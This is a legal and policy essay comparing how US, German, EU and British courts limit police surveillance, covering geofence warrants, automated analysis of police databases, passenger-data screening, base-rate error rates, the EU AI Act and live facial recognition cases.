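Cost matters to the first question. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's phone location records, partly because following someone for that long used to be difficult and expensive. Kerr, writing for Lawfare, read the decision as a clear case of equilibrium adjustment, in which courts change the level of Fourth Amendment protection to restore the earlier balance after technology shifts the government's power.

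The court went further on 29 June 2026, in a case about police searches of phone location data. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They used a geofence warrant, which makes a company disclose which phones were near a place at a certain time. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed the list to nine users and then to three, whose names Google disclosed. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

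In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court majority held that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to matter. The majority replied that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much information the police obtain. It also stressed that police can now reconstruct people's movements with no real effort.

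The American test asks only whether a search took place, so it avoids the problem of a scale that runs out. But finding a search only makes the warrant rules apply, and the court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant met them. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Chatrie will gain nothing, because courts may admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant. The ruling also concerns how police acquire data and barely addresses what they may do with data they already have.

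Lopez (2026) notes in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that agencies can also get around the warrant requirement by buying similar data from commercial vendors. A bipartisan Senate bill to restrict such purchases was still pending when she wrote in August.

Equilibrium adjustment does not determine how courts should decide such cases. In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026) supported the government in *Chatrie*. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he later called the opinion surprising and expansively pro-privacy.

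Google had already moved users' location histories from its own servers to their phones in July 2025, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This design change restored the kind of structural protection that Surden described, although Google could reverse it and other apps still collect locations.

### How many requests a judge can read

Both systems rely heavily on approval by a judge or another independent person, which works only if that person has time to think about each request. According to the *Chatrie* opinion, Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

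Judges did not always examine the warrants closely. Lopez reports that Google objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had signed, saying they were too broad, and that the police did not follow up on 2,500 of those. Some officers may have found other evidence in the meantime, but many of the requests were probably not essential. A single warrant can also require a huge search. Google had to search more than 500 million accounts to find the 19 phones near the credit union.

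As a rough estimate, a judge who spent half an hour on each request, six hours a day, 220 days a year, would handle 2,640 requests a year. At that rate, five or six full-time judges could approve all of Hesse's roughly 14,000 yearly cases in advance, which would be expensive but quite possible for a state of more than six million people. Approving a million identifications one by one would take about 380 judges a year, while the software could finish the searches in a week.

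Governments could reduce judges' workload by asking them to approve a whole category of searches at once. A judge would then have to predict what the software will find and about whom, which is more like reviewing a statute than a single request. A cap on the number of searches would help by forcing officers to choose the cases that matter most, as high costs once did. Where the CJEU's 2024 ruling requires independent review, governments cannot simply hand the approvals to software.

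### Software for overseers

Defenders of automated analysis can reply that cheap software helps overseers too. A platform can log every query, while officers who search paper files may leave no trace. A language model could compare the stated reason for each search with the case file and flag searches that don't fit, such as one for a former partner. If checking a search costs as much as identifying an account did in the experiment, reviewing all 14,000 of Hesse's yearly cases would cost between $14,000 and $56,000. A human inspector could check only a sample for that money.

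The idea is promising, but there is little public evidence that oversight bodies use language models this way or that the models catch abuse these bodies would otherwise miss. Work by Lermen and colleagues suggests that detecting abuse may be difficult. They doubt that AI companies can reliably detect people who use models to unmask others, because the task breaks down into harmless-looking steps such as summarising and ranking. An officer's searches could look equally harmless individually, so an auditor would have to examine them together.

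Finding a suspicious search also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by states, including number plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in the United Kingdom and a policing platform in China. It finds that human oversight can become worthless when the people who use a system don't follow its rules. An overseer with good software would still need complete logs, which the agency under review normally keeps, and the power to stop a search or punish an officer.

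## Limits on analysing data by machine

An overseer can object to a search only if some rule forbids it. European courts have set the main rules for automated analysis in three judgments. The CJEU ruled in 2020 on software that screens phone and internet records, and in 2022 on software that screens air passengers' bookings. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out the most general test in 2023, in a judgment on software that links police files.

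### Analysis as an interference of its own

German police may reuse much of the data they already hold. Under purpose limitation, an authority can treat data from an earlier case as a lead, without fresh suspicion, if it is still doing the same task and protecting the same interests, such as people's lives. If it wants the data for a different purpose, judges ask whether it could lawfully collect them again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. For example, officers who tapped a phone while looking for a kidnapper may later use the recordings to investigate a second kidnapping, but not a bicycle theft, because they could not lawfully have tapped a phone to investigate one. A stricter rule covers recordings from bugged homes and data from hacked devices, which officers may reuse only if there is a new danger serious enough to justify it.

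In its judgment of 16 February 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court kept these rules but required a separate justification for automated analysis, because software can produce information that no single file contained. How strong that justification must be depends on what the statute lets the software do.

### What makes analysis more serious

The type and amount of data matter most. Hesse's case management system held records of people who had reported crimes, witnessed them or been in traffic accidents. The state's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because having a record made a person involved. A single request for data on phones near a mast produced about 100,000 pieces of data, and the state's data protection officer reported that two years of such results were accessible. The ministry said it kept these data out of preventive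 searches, but the law did not clearly require this.

A legislature can reduce the interference by excluding sources such as intelligence files, social networks or biometric data. It can also set deletion dates, limit the number of users or make officers add files by hand for each search.

How intrusive an analysis is also depends on its method. The least intrusive method is to look up a name and return the matching records. Analysis is more intrusive when software follows a chain of links without further human input, searches for unusual patterns when there is no suspect, or rates how dangerous a person is.

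The judges also considered how often the software makes mistakes, how likely it is to discriminate, and whether anyone can trace how it reached a result. They accepted that automation could prevent some discrimination, but warned that it could also make discrimination worse. If nobody can trace a result, neither the person affected nor an overseer can find and correct an error.

A computer comparison takes seconds, and if it finds no match, nothing further happens to the person. The court counted this in the police's favour because it makes the interference less serious, even when the data cover a great many people.

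### The sliding scale

The court matched the conditions for using the software to the seriousness of the analysis.

| What the statute allows | Required danger | Interest the police must be protecting |
|---|---|---|
| Serious interference, such as detailed profiles of people's movements, behaviour or relationships | At least an identifiable danger | Particularly weighty, such as life, physical safety, liberty or the security of the state |
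| Less serious interference, first option | An identifiable danger | Of considerable weight, such as preventing fairly serious crime |
| Less serious interference, second option | A lower threshold may be enough | Particularly weighty |
| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find without automation, if "more slowly and laboriously", or that only identifies dangerous places | Purpose limitation may be enough | Depends on the rules for reusing the data |

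Even on the bottom row, the police need some grounds to analyse personal data. Every row also requires transparency, legal protection and oversight, including written reasons when officers analyse data to prevent crime.

An identifiable danger requires specific facts indicating what kind of incident may happen, that it may happen within a foreseeable time, and who may be involved. The police must know enough about these people to aim the measure mainly at them. General experience, such as knowing that burglars often reoffend, does not meet this standard. A credible report that two named men are collecting explosives for an attack on a market would probably be enough, even if nobody knows the date.

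A legislature that wants a lower threshold must write the main limits into the statute, including which databases the software may use, and must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The police can settle technical details but must publish them. The court insisted on this because people rarely learn that software has analysed their data, so they seldom bring the cases in which judges would normally clarify a vague power.

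In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of these options, especially the choice of databases. One likely reason is that the police value the software for searching nearly everything. In Hesse, they wanted the whole case management system on the platform because that system contained new information that no other police system had.

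### Why Hesse and Hamburg lost

Both states' laws allowed analysis in "justified individual cases" to prevent crimes on a list of serious offences. Because the laws put almost no limits on the data or methods used, the court applied the strictest standard on the scale, which neither law met because neither required an identifiable danger. The list also included preparatory acts, which can be crimes before anyone is in danger.

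Hesse replied that its police were more careful than the law required. Officers started with an actual or suspected crime and then asked whether similar crimes were likely to follow. But for some types of crime, they always assumed that more would follow. They also treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every search.

Purpose limitation works only if officers know where each piece of data came from, so the law required the data to be labelled. At the hearing, everyone who addressed the point agreed that the police were not adding the labels, and that labels alone would not have been enough. Without a reliable way to filter out data from phone taps or other intrusive measures, even the rule in the bottom row of the table is hard to follow.

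The court declared Hamburg's clause void. It let Hesse keep using its clause until a new law took effect, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because the clause mattered to police work and officers had not used its most far-reaching possibilities. Until then, these conditions applied:

- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious crime.
- The circumstances had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and endanger people's lives or physical safety, or the security of the state.
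- Officers had to explain in writing, for each case, why it met these conditions and how the data could help prevent the expected crime.
- Officers could not use information from bugged homes, hacked devices, phone taps, requests for traffic data, long-term observation, undercover investigators, informants or similarly intrusive measures.

The first two conditions were a stricter version of the practice Hesse had described, but did not require an identifiable danger. The court had just held that this practice could not justify so broad a law. The ban on the most sensitive data partly made up for this lower threshold, in line with the sliding scale. The conditions applied for just under five months, until Hesse's revised law took effect. They did not affect a separate clause on averting danger, which the police used in about 2,000 cases a year and which the court did not review.

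### Screening phone and internet records

The CJEU had already treated automated analysis as a separate interference in *La Quadrature du Net I*. The ruling covered the French terrorism-detection algorithms that the Constitutional Council had accepted in 2015. Phone and internet companies had to run these algorithms on all their customers' traffic and location data on request. The authorities chose the search parameters and learned a customer's identity only later.

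The CJEU still called the screening a particularly serious interference. The software checked everyone, including people with no known connection to terrorism, and the records could show what they had looked at online. The authorities could later identify anyone whose data matched.

The CJEU allowed such screening only under the conditions it set for general retention in the same ruling: a genuine threat to national security, a time limit and independent review. It also required the software's criteria to be reliable and specific enough to identify people who might reasonably be suspected of taking part in terrorism. The criteria may not treat a person's ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health as a sign of terrorism on its own. A human must re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone.

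The two courts therefore set different limits. German police may analyse their own files to prevent an identifiable danger to one person's life, but EU law does not let a state screen everyone's phone records for that purpose, because a threat to one person is not normally a threat to national security.

### Screening air passengers

Two years later, the CJEU accepted permanent screening of another kind of data, airline passengers' booking details. The case concerned a Belgian law implementing an EU directive on flights between the EU and other countries. Software compares details such as the itinerary, contact information, method of payment and baggage with databases and with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

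CJEU (2022), the ruling in the case brought by the Ligue des droits humains, left the directive in force but interpreted it narrowly. States may screen all passengers on flights into and out of the EU. They may screen everyone on flights within the EU only during a genuine terrorist threat, and otherwise must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports. The software may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. The judges feared that, with access to other databases, the state could build detailed profiles of people merely because they planned to fly.

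The court said the directive's requirement for "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, its criteria or their weight without human intervention or review. It added that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, human review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result.

The criteria must take account of facts that point away from guilt as well as towards it. They must not put people at a particular disadvantage because of characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin, even if the wording is neutral.

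Staff must then review every match individually, using clear and objective standards. They may not pass on a match if the review produces no reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to think the result is discriminatory. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

These human reviews matter a great deal because most of the software's matches were wrong. The court cited European Commission figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the software identified. The court still considered the system suitable because it had found some passengers who posed a risk, but said that its suitability essentially depended on the human reviews working properly.

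### Why most matches can be wrong

Even accurate software produces mostly false matches when it is used to find something rare. Suppose a state screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are planning a serious crime, with software that flags 99% of the planners and clears 99% of everyone else.

It finds 99 of the 100 planners. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or 99,999 innocent people. The share of matches that are correct is therefore:

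99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%

About one in 1,000 flagged people is a real target. Better software raises that share, but it has to be extremely accurate before even half its matches are correct.

| Accuracy | Real targets found | Innocent people flagged | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 99,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | About 100 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | About 100 | About 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
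| 99.999% | About 100 | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

German passenger data show a similar effect. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* gives figures for about 153 million passengers in 2024. Comparing their bookings with databases produced 207,409 matches. Staff checked these and passed on about 90,000. The remaining 117,000 or so amounted to fewer than one per thousand passengers but more than half of all matches.

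According to heise's *BKA*, the screening led to 1,525 arrests that year, or about one for every 100,000 passengers, which is as rare as the targets in the worked example. But the arrests came from matches with people the authorities were already looking for, so they provide little evidence of how well software can find unknown suspects.

Human review cannot fully solve this problem. If officers spent ten minutes on each match in the 99% example, the review would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for roughly ten full-time staff. Even if they recognised every real target and cleared 95% of the innocent people, about 5,000 would remain under suspicion, or some 50 for each target.

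Narrowing the search can help more. Suppose specific facts point to a group of 1,000 people, ten of whom are involved in a plot. The same 99% accurate software would flag about ten plotters and ten others, so half its matches would be right. The German court required an identifiable danger because of the burden on people's rights, but the requirement also makes the results more reliable.

### Does a language model use preset criteria?

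A language model learns from examples during training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers. The developer usually fixes those numbers before customers use the model, so a government could argue that the CJEU's ban does not apply because the model cannot change its own criteria while it screens passengers.

If an officer asks a model to flag bookings that look like human trafficking, the officer has set only the goal. The model's internal numbers determine which details count and how much, and nobody can read those numbers as a list of rules. The supplier may also update the model, which could change who gets flagged even though the officer's instruction stays the same.

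*A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the passenger ruling, reads the judgment as an attempt to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing the criteria. On that reading, the limit applies even if the model stops learning after training. This fits the court's reasons better, because a model that has stopped learning can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps learning. A model that determines by itself whom to flag should therefore not count as using preset criteria.

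A more limited use of AI could be lawful. A model might turn the free-text remarks in a booking into a few facts, such as a late change of route. An ordinary program could then apply written rules to those facts. Reviewers could compare each fact with the booking and check each rule.

The German court's approach depends less on whether software keeps learning. The judges recognised that even a program with fixed rules can be too complex for its users to follow, and they required legal protections for that case too. They said the police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, which they did not specify. They also warned that outsiders might secretly manipulate software from private companies or foreign states, or gain access to its data.

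### Is AI only a faster officer?

Governments may argue that language models belong on the bottom row of the German scale because the models do what officers could do "more slowly and laboriously". The court compares automated analysis with work done without automation, so its standard does not weaken as software improves.

The test becomes hard to apply when each search is simple but there are very many of them. An officer could realistically identify the owner of one anonymous account by hand, but no police force could do so for a million. If judges looked at each search separately, they might put the whole programme on the bottom row. They would do better to consider all the searches the law permits together and ask what the police could realistically have found without the software.

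### Can a reviewer trace the result?

The CJEU requires more than human approval of the final result. Anyone who faces action after a match must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't have to reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure, but judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them. The person concerned must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk.

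A platform that links records can meet this standard if it shows its sources. In the neighbour example, an officer can open the burglary file and the list of phones near the mast, and see the same number in both. The officer can then check whether the number still belongs to the neighbour and whether there is an innocent explanation.

The system that Lermen and colleagues built to compare large sets of accounts would be harder to review. A reviewer could check the details it extracts from someone's posts, but nobody can explain in ordinary terms why its search stage treats two people as similar. The language model that makes the final choice can generate reasons for it, but these may not reflect what produced the choice.

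A reviewer can check a quotation in a summary against the original message, but may have to read the whole file to find a message that the summary leaves out. If the police must do that every time, they lose much of the time that the summary saved.

Overseers could test the software for discrimination by running the same case twice, changing only a person's name to suggest a different ethnic background, and checking whether the result changes. Tests on thousands of cases can reveal discrimination that a reviewer would not notice in a single file. The German court suggested that the law may have to require the state to monitor complex software's performance over time. However, results averaged over many cases do not show why the software flagged a particular person.

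Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that the bills on automated analysis for Germany's federal police forces leave open important questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal protection.

### Merging databases before any search

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that a serious interference occurs when the police permanently merge their databases, before an officer starts the analysis on which most of the German debate focuses. The merged collection includes data on victims, witnesses and people with no connection to a crime, whether or not anyone ever searches it. Botta considers this enough to make the existing and planned German powers unconstitutional, because they set neither a threshold for adding people's data nor a limit on how long it may be kept there.

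The police can reply that they already hold these data lawfully, and that copying them to another system reveals nothing until somebody searches it. Hesse also told the court that its platform regularly synchronised with the original databases, which helped it meet their deletion deadlines. On that account, the merged database does not keep anyone's data for longer than the original databases do.

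The 2023 judgment does not settle the matter. The court described joining previously separate data as part of the interference, but it was reviewing the conditions for analysis, not the underlying permanent database. Botta's argument is still persuasive because merging removes a practical barrier for everyone in the files at once. The argument also fits the CJEU's treatment of storage as an interference in itself.

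Police could avoid a permanent collection by linking databases only for a particular search and deleting the combined copy afterwards. This would probably be slower, and police might miss connections that appear only when the software keeps checking new data. But they would need a reason before combining the files. If courts accepted Botta's argument, people could also challenge the merged database itself, without having to show how police had searched it.

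### What the AI Act adds

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates both AI systems and the people who use them. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, concludes that police analysis tools will regularly count as "high-risk" under the act. The act's list of high-risk uses includes profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, test accuracy and keep technical documentation. The systems must record events automatically and allow effective human oversight. Police forces must put trained staff in charge of that oversight and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Before first using such a system, they must assess how it could affect fundamental rights.

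Since February 2025, the act has also banned authorities from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits. They may still use AI to support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Separate rules cover live face recognition.

These duties could give courts and overseers much better evidence, especially about errors and how officers use the software. They do not replace the German threshold, because the act does not generally specify what danger must exist before the police may analyse someone's data. A well-tested and fully documented system can still be disproportionate if officers may use it on everyone's records to prevent minor crime. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, so it does not cover some of the most powerful surveillance software.

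The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as policing, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Under the 2024 text, a system already in use when the duties start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that already has an analysis platform could therefore use it for years before most of the new duties apply to it.

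## Face recognition in public places

Live face recognition collects and analyses data almost simultaneously, whereas Hesse's platform could only analyse existing records. It then deletes most of the data, so rules on storage do little to limit it. British judges have reviewed it case by case under the European Convention on Human Rights, while the EU has banned most live use by police.

### From a face to an alert

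The police start with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. Software measures each face and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. A camera then films a street, and the software makes a template of every face it detects and compares it with the templates from the watchlist. If two templates are similar enough to pass a preset threshold, the software alerts an officer, who looks at both images and decides whether to approach the person. If nothing matches, the software deletes the template at once.

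After-the-fact recognition searches a database for the face in a stored image, such as a CCTV still or a photo from social media. The police can spend days on the search and cover far more faces than they can with live recognition. They also often use pictures taken for another purpose, so purpose limitation matters more here.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) cites tests of the software used by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly matched one face in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000 people, and one in 60,000 against a watchlist of 1,000. Both results equal roughly two errors per 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a watchlist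 of ten million people would wrongly flag about one passer-by in six. To search for that many people live, the police would have to raise the threshold substantially, and would then miss more of them.

### Cardiff: a bad framework and a proportionate use

South Wales Police began testing live face recognition at public events in 2017. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, passed the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street that December and was near them again at a defence exhibition three months later. He was not on a watchlist, so the software would have deleted its biometric template of his face almost immediately.

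Bridges won his appeal in August 2020, mainly because the rules left officers too much discretion. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal objected that nothing clearly limited where the cameras could go or who could be on a watchlist. One watchlist category covered anyone the police wanted intelligence about. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) notes there was no clear evidence that it was.

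Bridges lost on proportionality, although his lawyers wanted the judges to count everyone the cameras had scanned, and the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible and that balancing was "not a question of simple multiplication". Alexy's formula leaves open how to count a small burden on a great many people, and this is one answer. German judges do take the numbers into account.

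The British courts' view that face recognition has a negligible effect on each person depends heavily on the software deleting face templates. If the police changed the software to keep every template, which they could do without moving any cameras, they could trace people's movements from camera to camera, and the effect on each person would no longer be negligible.

The judges also said that if someone challenged a general policy, it might be right to weigh the policy's effect on everyone, but Bridges had complained only about what the police did to him.

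### London: a policy that passed

In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people, as his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He eventually proved his identity with a picture of his passport photo.

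The Met replaced its policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the new version, which allows live recognition in three situations:

- at "hotspots" for crime or missing people
- to protect major infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be.

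A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district, either for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising. The police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The claimants' expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, calculated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras across 85% of the Met's territory, though a later calculation gave 62%.

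On 21 April 2026, the High Court dismissed the case. Holgate and Farbey found Utley's figures unhelpful because other parts of the policy also limit deployments and a power can be broad without being arbitrary. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the policy has detailed rules on who can be on a watchlist and where cameras can go. The judges in the Cardiff case had found no clear guidance on either point. Senior officers in London must also approve each deployment.

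Thompson and Carlo challenged a general policy but did not argue that it was disproportionate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) identifies significant questions that this narrow challenge left unanswered. The most important, which the Cardiff judges had also left open, is whether the benefits of routine scanning outweigh its effect on everyone scanned. Bridges had raised proportionality but challenged only particular uses, so neither judgment answered that question for London. The claimants planned to appeal, according to *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026).

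A proper balancing exercise would need better evidence. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues report that the Met's watchlists contain 10,000 to 17,000 names. On average, a deployment finds 0.06% of them, or about six people from a list of 10,000. The Met deletes the lists afterwards, which protects the people on them but prevents outsiders from checking how many wanted people the cameras missed.

### What British police have done since

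In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in 203 deployments. The software issued 2,077 alerts, and officers made 962 arrests, or about one for every 3,300 faces. Ten alerts were false, eight of them involving Black people. These cases are too few to establish bias, but they justify checking for it.

The software has become much more accurate in practice. In an early period of the South Wales trial, 208 of 290 alerts (72%) were false. In London, 2.1% of alerts were false between January and early September 2024, and about 0.5% in the year to September 2025. Greater accuracy strengthens the police's case in any balancing exercise, but it does not reduce the number of people they scan. False alerts could also rise again if the Met lengthened its watchlists or lowered its match threshold.

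The Met has since tried mounting cameras on lampposts, with officers monitoring them remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to put such cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, told reporters that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

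Live facial recognition is also spreading beyond the policing of crime. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government documents that set out its use for administrative immigration enforcement. The3million, a campaign group representing EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag the wrong people. Even perfect face matching would not prevent this, because the error would be in the record.

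Parliament has not yet passed a law specifically on police face recognition. The government published its plans in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog. The rules would form part of a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, and the existing surveillance commissioner supports them but wants more detail on oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). Until such a law takes effect, the Met can rewrite the document that sets the main limits on where it may scan and whom it may look for.

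### A protester in Moscow

The ECtHR considered a much easier case in 2023. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist, and police found pictures of him on Telegram. *Glukhin v. Russia*, a summary on the Estonian human rights site inimoigustegiid.ee, reports his claim that police used face recognition to identify him from screenshots, then live recognition to find and arrest him in the underground several days later. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notifying the authorities.

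Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition software, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The European Court of Human Rights (2023) accepted his account anyway, because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly and the government had not explicitly denied using the software. Without that inference, a state could defeat such claims by keeping no records.

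In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. According to the headnote, identifying him with facial recognition met no "pressing social need", and using the technology against peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. The court also required detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live recognition. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, points out that the court did not find the technology incompatible with human rights. A state could therefore still win a case about scanning a station for a murder suspect.

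### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The AI Act's ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Police in the EU may not use live recognition in publicly accessible places except for three purposes:

- to search for missing people, or for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
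- to find suspects or offenders in cases of listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

These exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use, and the approval must be limited in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, officers may start first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. The police must also report each use to the data protection authority and the body that supervises AI systems.

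Hesse soon used the exceptions. It changed its police law in December 2024, and in July 2025 its police began using live face recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station, for searches a judge has approved.

The Met's hotspot deployments would be illegal under these rules because their watchlists can include people wanted for theft or immigration offences, and a police officer, not a judge, authorises each deployment.

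The ban does not cover after-the-fact recognition, which the act treats as high-risk. The act will require approval for many searches for suspects, and will forbid untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. But the Commission proposed to postpone these and other duties.

### Hungary as a test

On 18 March 2025, one day after the bill was introduced, Hungary's parliament passed a law prohibiting assemblies that breach a 2021 ban on showing or promoting homosexuality to minors. The law was obviously aimed at the Budapest Pride march. It made taking part in a banned assembly a petty offence with a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and allowed the police to use face recognition to identify participants.

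The AI Act clearly forbids police from using live face recognition to identify people at a banned march, because attending one is not on its list of serious crimes. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs, so the government could call the system after-the-fact recognition. The act partly addresses this argument by counting a search with only a short delay as live. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission suggests that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. The ban would apply if the institute identified a marcher during the parade, but probably not if it identified the same marcher from the same photograph a day later.

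Under the Convention, the delay matters much less. Glukhin was also a peaceful demonstrator accused of a petty offence, and the police first identified him from old pictures. On that precedent, Hungary would very probably lose. But the court ruled almost four years after Glukhin's arrest, and the march was only three months away.

More than 100,000 people marched on 28 June 2025, despite a police ban and new cameras along the route. In July, the police announced that they would not take action against participants, although no court had required this. The threat of identification did not stop a mass protest, but we cannot tell from the turnout how many people, if any, it kept at home. A smaller march would have been much easier to punish. In January 2026, prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, with organising the event, a charge that did not require face recognition software.

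Viktor Orbán's government lost the April 2026 election. Later that month, the CJEU ruled that the 2021 law the assembly ban relied on breached EU law. The case was not about face recognition, so it did not settle how to distinguish live from after-the-fact identification.

### Which limit is easier to enforce, and which to widen

A fixed ban is easier to enforce than a proportionality test. An inspector can check whether a judge signed an order and whether the crime is on the list, without estimating how much safer a camera makes a street. Officers also know whether a use is legal before they switch the system on. But a ban covers only what its definitions include, as the Hungarian case shows. The EU could close that gap by banning any identification of people merely for attending a peaceful assembly, however long the police wait before identifying them.

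A legislature can also weaken a ban by adding a crime to its list of exceptions. Changing the AI Act's list takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so one government cannot do it alone. A national ban would offer much less protection against a government with a secure majority. Hungary's parliament, for example, created its new power in only a day.

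No national parliament can amend the Convention, so balancing under it is the better protection against a hostile majority. But balancing can become more permissive without a vote, as software improves and the police can point to more arrests. The watchlists in the Cardiff case contained 400 to 800 people. The Met's are now more than ten times as long, yet in 2026 the High Court still relied on the Cardiff judges' view that scanning a passer-by has a negligible effect.

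## Intelligence services and the national security exception

Shaun Thompson learned that the Met had misidentified him because officers stopped him in the street. People misidentified by an intelligence service may never find out. These services also gather far more data than a street camera does. The CJEU has set Europe's strictest limits on surveillance, but it has the least control over intelligence services.

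### Where EU law stops

Under Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the "sole responsibility" of each member state. The British government relied on this article before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Privacy International* (2020). Ministers had used a 1984 telecommunications law to secretly order phone and internet companies to pass their customers' traffic and location data in bulk to GCHQ and to MI5, the domestic security service. The government argued that neither the transfer nor the agencies' later use of the data fell within the EU's powers.

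The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which had referred the case, partly agreed, finding that the conditions the CJEU set in 2016 would frustrate the agencies' work and put national security at risk. Thirteen states intervened in support of the governments in this case and the parallel French and Belgian ones, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

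The CJEU rejected the argument because a state that makes companies process their customers' data is regulating those companies, and the ePrivacy Directive covers them whatever the state's purpose. It then held that even national security cannot justify what FRA's *CJEU Case C-623/17 / Judgment* (2020) calls "general and indiscriminate transmission" to intelligence agencies. On the same day, however, in *La Quadrature du Net I*, it allowed states to make companies store everyone's records for a limited time in an emergency.

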